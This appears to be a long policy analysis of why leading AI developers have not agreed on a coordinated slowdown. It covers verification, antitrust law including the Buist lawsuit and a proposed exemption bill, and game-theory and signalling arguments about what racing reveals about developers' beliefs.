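An agreement that included the leading Chinese companies could still be undermined by newcomers. A joint pause would let newcomers catch up with the paused developers, and perhaps hire their frustrated researchers. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. The main barrier to entry is compute, which only a handful of companies own or rent in the necessary quantities. A pause that covered cloud providers and chipmakers could therefore stop most newcomers without anyone having to identify them in advance.

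Open-weight models are a different problem, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anybody with enough chips can train it further, and no evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI would see this. A ban on releasing new open models would keep publicly available models from improving much, but a pause in frontier development without that ban would let them catch up. Even then, a small group with a downloaded model could do harm more easily than it could take the lead in AI development, which still takes enormous compute.

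### Could a few people simply arrange it?

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely:

- High trust: each is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: each gains more when all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a developer loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
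- Low advantage: a developer gains less by exploiting others who cooperate.
- Shared downside: each loses more when nobody cooperates.

Which of these conditions would help depends on the game the developers are in. In the first section's stag hunt, raising the payoff for cooperating alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust threshold from 50 percent to 33 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither that change nor perfect trust would help. Cooperating with a cooperative rival could have a higher payoff than exploiting it only if the shared upside were larger or the advantage from exploiting it were smaller. Embedded evaluators mainly build trust and Amodei's limit keeps exposure low, so neither would be enough if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

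Askell and her colleagues also recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about how hard cooperation is. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) suspected that this mistake is widespread. Writing in April, she asked what the difficulty was, given that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all warn of the danger and are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. She thought that if the four decided to pause together, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause. She also asked whether they had no way to contact China's leader, or nothing he wanted. She didn't feel that they were trying as hard as they could.

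Events in September partly supported her view. All four endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, without a summit or a treaty. But they did not name a speed, and the best reply to her starts there. Four people can agree quickly, but for as long as the agreement lasts, each has to rely on the others' work, which he can't see. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and skill at negotiating doesn't provide the tools it lacks. The four also can't bind everyone who matters. OpenAI's board removed Altman for several days in 2023, Hassabis works for Alphabet, and the president opposes pacing. An agreement might also expose their companies to antitrust suits.

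That reply explains why developers have not arranged a reliable pause, but not why they have not done more to prepare for one. Grace's challenge still applies to the steps they could take without first trusting one another, which include proposing a common measure of speed, suggesting a trigger and an adjudicator, and paying for research on verification.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks an unrestrained race among a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and would not want the four to settle the matter even if they could. He points out that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is currently winning. A rival has the same objection to a pause that would keep every company in its current position.

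## How far does antitrust law explain the lack of coordination?

Developers might hesitate to sign a slowdown agreement even if they trusted one another and could check each other's conduct, because their customers could sue them for it. American antitrust law is based on the assumption that customers lose when rivals agree to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

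Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including those that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Once a court puts an agreement in this category, it does not consider the companies' reasons for making it or weigh the agreement's effects.

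The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an agreed slowdown cut the value of the service by a tenth for a year. Their losses are $240 million and the award is $720 million, which they could collect in full from any one of the companies that made the agreement. The DOJ can also prosecute individuals, who face up to ten years in prison, though it generally reserves prosecution for price-fixing and similar cartels.

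### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Competitors restrict output when they agree to limit what they produce, develop or make available. A joint pause would be such an agreement, so Felstead, a lawyer who studies antitrust and AI, thinks a court might condemn it per se. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

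The same case gives the developers some reason to hope that a court would not apply the per se rule to them. It concerned a limit on televised college football games, and the Court used the rule of reason instead because teams cannot stage a contest without agreeing on some rules, although the NCAA still lost. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that judges may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, as would be the case with a pause in AI development.

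Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to show harm to competition, which would be easy because customers would get better models later. The developers would then have to show a benefit to competition, which is much harder. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to bad and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and the usual argument for pacing is that competition makes AI dangerous.

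Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and it is unclear where a lower risk of extinction would fit. The developers might do better to argue that safety is part of the quality of their product. The plaintiffs could reply that each company is free to compete on safety on its own, or that outside evaluators would achieve as much while restricting competition less.

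Governments have brought cases over agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the DOJ sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the development of cleaner diesel systems. An AI pause would be morally different, because it would hold back technology that might endanger the public, while the carmakers allegedly held back technology that protected it. But a court applying the per se rule would not consider that difference.

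European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, but it makes an exception for those that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. A 2023 EU regulation also exempts some joint research. But in a passage that Felstead quotes, the regulation justifies this partly by the "quicker launch" of new products, a reason that supports joint safety research more than a pause.

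### Agreement or imitation

A developer that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, which requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot rely only on competitors' similar behavior. Companies with few rivals may watch one another and adjust, as long as each decides for itself. Each of Fudenberg and Koh's two firms keeps to a safe pace because it expects that speeding up would lead the other to do the same, so both could slow down lawfully.

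Developers would find it harder to coordinate without doing anything a court would treat as an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing restrictions, and each could see that the others had received it. They all adopted restrictions of the kind it proposed. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had agreed among themselves. A court could treat a public essay inviting rivals to slow down like that letter if the rivals then slowed down.

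The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts, under a separate statute on unfair competition. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which it would stop fighting its only rival for market share. A developer that offers to slow down if others do therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that simply slows down.

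Embedded evaluators give the companies a legally safer way to watch one another. If each company hires its own evaluator and the evaluator publishes its findings, rivals learn how fast the company is moving without any agreement between them. They must still decide separately how to respond. Sharing the findings privately would be riskier, because courts also look closely at exchanges of sensitive commercial information between competitors.

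### The coordinated pausing scheme

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
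3. The other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, developers investigate the capability and add precautions.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A stops work, and so does company B, whose similar model has not failed any test. B's pause protects A from being overtaken, which gives A a reason to look for dangers and report them honestly. B's pause is also the hardest part of the arrangement to defend in court, because B's customers must wait for a model that nobody has found to be dangerous.

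Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | How it works | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to submit to tests, report failures and pause | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
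| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | In between, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

An auditor who applied fixed tests with no discretion would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But separate contracts with the auditor would not necessarily protect them. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt with a common partner, and the Court still found a conspiracy.

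Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help to prove an illegal agreement. In June, Anthropic asked for a trigger, an exit rule and an adjudicator. With each of these, rivals would know better what they could rely on, but a plaintiff would also have useful evidence. Notifying competitors proves that they communicated, and a penalty for leaving proves that they were bound. Developers can reduce their legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but then nobody has much reason to rely on those promises.

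Antitrust law also makes distrust between developers harder to overcome, because it interferes with the contracts, inspections and penalties that people who don't trust each other usually rely on to cooperate. If developers did agree to a pause, a court could end it by injunction at a time none of them had chosen, so each would have a reason to prepare for that.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages, an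 injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Dario Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The alleged harm is that a slowdown reduces the value of a paid subscription, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

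The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. If the court applied the per se rule, the companies' motives would not matter.

Much of the complaint concerns permission to coordinate. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption, but a cautious lawyer who read the complaint might still advise a client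 not to raise the subject in public.

The plaintiffs would have the most trouble proving that there was an agreement. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not promise to do anything, and sharing a rival's opinion is different from agreeing to act on it. Much of the essay also asked the government to act, and under the Supreme Court's 1961 *Noerr* decision, companies may lobby together even for a law that would limit competition. Lehane's statement is better evidence for the plaintiffs because it describes private work between competitors. But that work may have concerned evaluators or safety standards without limiting how fast the companies develop AI.

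Proving harm would also be difficult. To collect damages, subscribers would have to show that their chatbots were worse than they would have been without the agreement. They sued within a week, before a slowdown could have had much effect, and METR's November estimate shows little sign that Anthropic's progress has slowed since the suit. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, so that part of the case may be easier to sustain.

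The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the companies win because they never agreed to anything, the ruling will confirm that they had no binding slowdown but leave open whether one would be legal. If the plaintiffs prove their account, it will show that the companies coordinated more than outsiders knew.

### Washington's response

Federal policy on collaboration between competitors was already unsettled. In December 2024 the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into replacing them. Several groups, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked the agencies to say what AI companies may do together on safety and security. Congress received a bill on the subject in July. When Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* appeared some time later, the agencies had not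 issued the guidance these groups wanted.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so Felstead thought he might welcome new ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned AI companies' sincerity in asking for both stricter safety rules and permission to agree on limits. The two requests are compatible, since a developer that wanted a joint slowdown could get one through either, but a developer that wanted protection from competition might also make both.

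The companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the leading companies want to protect their position from challengers. This criticism fits the president's view that a slowdown would help China, and it makes the DOJ unlikely to respond favorably while he is in office.

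Some members of Congress have been more receptive. In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed protecting companies that share information to coordinate delays (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in the year. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill in both chambers, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House. So Congress had the text of a possible waiver before Amodei asked for one.

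### Would the bill allow a pause?

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies go well beyond conversations and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce specified risks. These include help with biological weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. The companies would first have to give the DOJ written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval.

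Even with this protection, customers could sue, and the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the action to serve any other purpose. A company that was selling shares to the public, or that would keep its lead during the pause, might struggle to prove its purpose even if its fears were sincere.

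The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An administration that believed a slowdown would help China could therefore use the provision against an agreement the bill was meant to protect. A court would have to accept the argument, but the companies could not be sure in advance that their agreement would stand.

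### The dispute over an exemption

Just Security's article argues for the bill. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, so they are defending a proposal they helped shape. They argue that in-house lawyers cannot approve quick contact between researchers at rival companies while the law is unclear, and that guidance from federal agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google, trade associations and AI policy groups among the bill's supporters.

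The proposed model is the antitrust treatment of cybersecurity. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an explicit exemption 20 months later. At that pace, guidance issued in December 2026 would be followed by a statute in August 2028. Sharing information about attacks is also much easier to justify than a pause, because companies that do it can still compete as hard as before.

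*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the *Buist* plaintiffs, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His objection applies even to developers that honestly fear AI, because they could still choose a limit that suited them, and a pause that froze the present ranking would greatly benefit whoever was in the lead. The bill would also keep the companies' notices to the DOJ from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn what the companies had agreed to.

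Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption but wants a narrow way to allow safety agreements, and he examines several existing tools that might provide one.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge a registered joint research project by the rule of reason, and the companies pay only actual damages if they lose. In the earlier example, that would cut the award from $720 million to $240 million. The act could help companies run safety research together, but it could not protect a pause because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow limits tied to particular dangers, provided they are temporary, public and open to review.

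Companies can also ask the DOJ for a business review, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a proposed agreement. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too long when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. That objection is much weaker for a pause, because Anthropic published its proposal in June and developers would need months anyway to agree on terms and work out how to verify compliance. A favourable review would not stop private lawsuits, but it would be valuable evidence of good faith.

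The simplest legal solution is to make the pause compulsory. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so a speed limit like the one Amodei outlined in November would not need an antitrust exemption.

### What the companies could do anyway

If the law were the main obstacle, the developers should have used the lawful alternatives readily. Their record is mixed.

| Step | Legal position | What the companies have done |
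|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Lawful | OpenAI paused some training twice, for less than four weeks in all |
| Ask for a compulsory speed limit | Lawful, even jointly | Amodei outlined one, but the four companies have made no joint public request |
| Ask for an exemption | Lawful | Companies approached Congress and regulators, and Google supports the July bill |
| Ask the DOJ to review a draft agreement | Available, but slow | No publicly known request |
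| Register joint safety research | Available, but not for a pause | No publicly known registration |
| Admit evaluators who publish their findings | Low risk if each company decides alone | Anthropic and OpenAI have begun |

The developers' failure to slow down is by itself weak evidence about the law's effect either way, as the earlier games showed. Their failure to request a review is stronger evidence, because drafting an agreement and sending it to the DOJ would not have required any company to slow down. It would also have forced them to agree on how fast to go, what would trigger the agreement and who would judge, which they have not done in public. They may have expected a hostile answer, particularly after September, or feared that a draft would become evidence against them. But neither worry would have prevented them from publishing separate proposals to the government.

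Several refusals also have explanations that don't involve antitrust. Felstead himself thinks no company paused after the March 2023 open letter because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei cited China at Davos, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it weakened its safety policy.

These public explanations may leave out legal advice, which is confidential. Concern about antitrust predates September, so the companies did not invent it then as an excuse. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in a 2024 submission to a federal agency, and the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned the same year that in-house lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in off-the-record meetings.

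The best evidence that the law changes the companies' behaviour concerns distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Chinese developers have been doing this with American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all lose from it and could fight it without slowing down. Yet Meserole testified to Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He wanted the problem solved, so he had some reason to stress the obstacle. But if companies avoid even that conversation, their lawyers would surely object to a contract limiting the speed of development.

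Legal risk has not always stopped the companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with its rivals for weeks without an exemption. American antitrust law also does not explain why SpaceXAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum while six of its competitors share information there, or why Chinese developers show so little interest in a slowdown.

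Legal risk and distrust both discourage cooperation in the stag hunt from the first section, where a player does better by cooperating only if they are more than 50 percent confident that the other player will too. If joint cooperation carries an expected legal cost of 0.5, that threshold rises to 67 percent, and if the cost is 1 or more, cooperating is never the better choice. Removing the cost returns the threshold to 50 percent, but players who are only 30 percent confident in each other will still defect.

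Antitrust law is reason enough for American developers not to sign a detailed pause agreement today, and it probably explains much of their reluctance to share information about unreleased models. It explains much less of their failure to agree on what a slowdown would mean. If Congress passed an antitrust exemption, developers would still lack a common measure of speed and a way to verify what a rival was training, and they would still have to decide what to do about China.

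## What does a refusal to coordinate reveal about beliefs?

Distrust, weak verification and antitrust law could each explain why a developer that wants to slow down has not done so. Many critics prefer the simpler explanation that the developers do not believe their own warnings.

The argument is most persuasive when it starts from ordinary life. A parent who thought a job had a one in ten chance of killing the children would resign that day. An airline that thought a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing would not fly it, whatever its competitors were doing. Several heads of AI companies have estimated the danger from AI at about this level. They are rich, no law requires them to train another model, and Associated Press reporters pointed out in September that their companies could in theory slow down at any time. They carry on, so it seems they can't really believe what they say.

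David Sacks used this argument in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to coordinate. The easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it" (quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he suggested that a refusal might reveal "an election-season psyop" as well as a bid for regulatory capture. Two years earlier, Salon (2024) had raised the same doubt about people who warn of extinction while funding or founding AI companies. If they are so worried, it asked, "why are they participating in it?" Some readers of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread went further, according to Goedecke in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, and thought that anybody who believed AI might cause extinction would be bombing data centres instead of posting.

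Karpf makes a more modest claim in his September essay on who should pace the frontier. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". On this view, Amodei does have fears, and his conduct shows how he ranks them against his ambitions.

Sacks also refused to give the companies an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", Constantin reports. They could take up his dare by slowing down alone and bearing the whole burden, or by making an agreement that their customers could sue over. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying "this is becoming a panic". He was not frightened himself, so he had little reason to mind if nobody took up the dare.

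### Three beliefs that lead to racing

A developer that thinks the danger is low will race. A developer that thinks the danger is high may also race if it expects its rivals to carry on without it, or if it thinks AI is very dangerous in careless hands but much less so in its own. Amodei comes close to this last view in his November essay, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small.

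An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a developer's racing reveals about its beliefs. Suppose the observer starts by giving these three beliefs probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. The table also lists assumed probabilities that a developer with each belief would race, and that it would reject a joint pause that is lawful and fully verified. All the starting figures are invented for illustration.

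| Developer's belief | Starting probability | Chance of racing | Probability after it races | Chance of rejecting the pause | Probability after it rejects the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | 40% | 95% | 41% | 80% | 64% |
| The risk is high, and rivals will not stop | 30% | 90% | 29% | 10% | 6% |
| The risk is high, but lower if it wins | 30% | 90% | 29% | 50% | 30% |

The 41 percent comes from multiplying the starting probability of each belief by the chance that a developer who holds it races. This gives 0.38, 0.27 and 0.27, which add up to 0.92, and 0.38 is 41 percent of 0.92. Seeing a developer race barely changes the observer's estimate because developers nearly always race, whichever of the three beliefs they hold.

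Rejecting the pause raises the observer's probability that the developer thinks the risk is low much more, from 40 percent to 64. (If the observer saw the developer race and then reject the pause, it would reach 65.) A developer that raced only because it distrusted its rivals no longer has that reason, since inspectors would now catch them if they cheated. It should reject the pause only rarely, while a developer that thinks the risk is low is eight times as likely to reject it. The probability that the developer thinks itself safer than its rivals stays at 30 percent, so even after this refusal the observer can't tell whether the developer thinks the risk is low or just trusts itself more than its rivals.

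Critics who treat racing as strong evidence that a developer thinks the risk is low must assume that developers who thought it high would seldom race. If such developers would race only one time in ten, seeing a developer race would raise the probability that it thinks the risk is low from 40 percent to 86 percent. If they would race half the time, the probability would rise to 56 percent. The comparison of an AI company to a parent or an airline is therefore sound if developers who thought the risk high would seldom race. But a parent who resigns removes the danger to the children, and an airline that grounds its plane prevents the crash, while a developer that stops may leave the danger almost as large as before.

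Nobody has yet offered the developers a joint pause of the kind in the table. Inspectors lack the tools to verify one fully, and American law does not clearly allow one. Refusing such an offer would reveal the most about developers' beliefs, but they have not had the chance to refuse one, so critics have mostly had to argue from the fact that developers are racing.

### Working backwards from the payoffs

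In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a developer with one rival races if it puts the chance of disaster below 10 percent, or if its trust in the rival is below a certain threshold. An observer who sees it race learns that at least one of these is true, but not which.

An observer who assumes the developer's warnings are sincere can estimate how much it trusts its rival. If the developer says the danger is 15 percent and races anyway, it must think its rival is less than 63 percent likely to pause. If it says 30 percent, that limit falls to 26 percent. Anyone who doubts the warnings can explain the same conduct without assuming that the developer distrusts its rival.

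Now suppose the observer knows how much the developer trusts its rival, perhaps because inspectors have reported to both. A developer that races despite seeing a 50 percent chance that its rival would pause must put the danger below 18 percent. If it races despite being 95 percent sure that its rival would pause, it must put the danger below about 10.5 percent. Better verification would therefore help outsiders judge developers' beliefs as well as help developers cooperate, because it would reduce the distrust that could otherwise explain racing.

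Even then, the figure would cover only the developer's own AI, and it depends on what the developer wants. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1, the crossover would rise from 10 percent to 25 percent. A developer could then turn down a pause it trusted while believing that it had a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. That would be reckless, but it wouldn't show that the developer disbelieved in the risk. A developer that highly values AI's benefits also has more to lose from a delay. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Somebody with that experience could fear AI a good deal and still find a long pause hard to accept.

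### When a warning is cheap

If conduct reveals so little, perhaps observers should listen to what developers say. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a message can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests differ.

In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a receiver does not. The receiver hears the sender's message and then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to exceed it by a fixed amount, *b*. Here, the true number could represent how dangerous AI is, and the receiver's number could represent how strictly the government regulates it.

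If *b* is 0.1, a company can't credibly report the exact danger, because it would always gain by exaggerating slightly. It can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the government hears "below", it picks 0.15, the average of the values from 0 to 0.3, and if it hears "above", it picks 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants the government to pick 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the government learns nothing from any message.

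A company known to want strict rules can therefore give only a vague warning, since "above" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the company instead wants rules 0.1 laxer than the truth would justify, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and its warning places the danger between 0.7 and 1. How much an observer should learn from a warning depends on whether the observer thinks the company wants rules that are too strict or too lax.

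Commentators disagree about whether to believe AI companies' warnings about their technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, so when AI companies ask for limits, "Maybe we should believe them." Others think such warnings are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats extinction warnings as advertisements for the technology's power. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks such stories bring press coverage and impress investors.

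Investors did not behave as if a slowdown would enrich the industry. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that world markets dipped on the Monday after the September statements. But Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed then, so the dip is not direct evidence of how their own backers reacted. An investor could also dislike a slowdown and still be impressed by a company whose product seems to need one.

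The dates of the warnings are better evidence, because people can't have been protecting a business they did not yet own. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page discussion of AI risk that Amodei took part in in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. This makes it very unlikely that he invented his fears to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence that those fears still guide his actions, since a person can keep a belief but act on it less as the rewards for ignoring it grow.

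Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but the result still shows that people can hold this belief without having an AI company to promote.

### When a signal is costly

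An act can convey more than a message if the act requires some sacrifice. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why. In his example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and the rest produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. It would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't get it. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education, even if those workers learned nothing from it.

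An expensive act is evidence of a quality, such as worry about safety, only if the act is a worse deal for people who lack that quality. Suppose a delay costs any developer 5 in lost business and earns it 3 in goodwill from regulators and recruits. A worried developer values the added safety at 8 and gains 6 overall. An unworried developer values it at 1 and loses 1, so only the worried one delays. If the goodwill were worth 5, the unworried developer would delay too, and observers could not use the delay to tell which developers were worried. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of the companies' sacrifices whenever looking worried brings large benefits.

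Some of the clearest evidence of what people at AI companies believe has come from those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, as Alexander recounts. Coxon gave up shares too. An employee who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to do either. These sacrifices show that some people inside the companies are very frightened, but those who made them no longer decide what the companies do.

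### A company is not one mind

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers who stayed choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Private conversations are better evidence of fear than public essays because the speakers have no investors or regulators to impress, although outsiders know about these conversations only through colleagues' accounts.

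Still, a company's conduct may not match the beliefs of the people who run it. Suppose three directors vote on whether to join a pause, and each will vote for it only if they believe both that the danger is high and that rivals would keep their word.

| | Is the danger high? | Would rivals keep their word? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Pause |
| Director B | Yes | No | Race |
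| Director C | No | Yes | Race |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Race |

Most of the directors think the danger is high and most think rivals would keep their word, yet the board votes to race. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It would be wrong to infer from the vote that most directors doubt the danger or that most distrust the company's rivals.

OpenAI is a less clear example. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei and Brockman drew opposite conclusions about what the company should do. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman published a memo arguing for shared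 limits on how far AI may surpass people. Brockman may have changed his mind, or Hedley may have remembered him unfairly. In either case, it would have been misleading to attribute a single belief to OpenAI in 2017, and it probably still is.

### A test from lobbying

A company can keep up with its competitors while lobbying for a law that would bind every developer. Its lobbying could therefore reveal whether it wants collective restraint, even when its conduct does not.

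Two participants in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good efficiently, disagreed about what such a test would show. One argued that the coordination problem is real, because a developer counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors would create anyway, while a slight lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy. This participant thought company leaders who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more would still reject an indefinite ban, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. But most of those who expected to succeed would, in this participant's view, want a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it.

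The other participant doubted that competition makes developers go much faster than would be good for society, because developers bear much of the risk they create and receive much of the benefit, and some political forces already slow AI down. As a test, this participant suggested that companies that preferred collective restraint but felt compelled to race would lobby for measures to slow everyone while going as fast as they could themselves. The participant knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that the companies did not want to go much slower.

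Whether a developer supports a binding law with inspections is a good test of whether it wants restraint. Such a law does not require the developer to believe its rivals' promises, so distrust is no excuse for opposing it. The test may miss a developer that wants restraint but considers lobbying hopeless or expects the law to be badly written.

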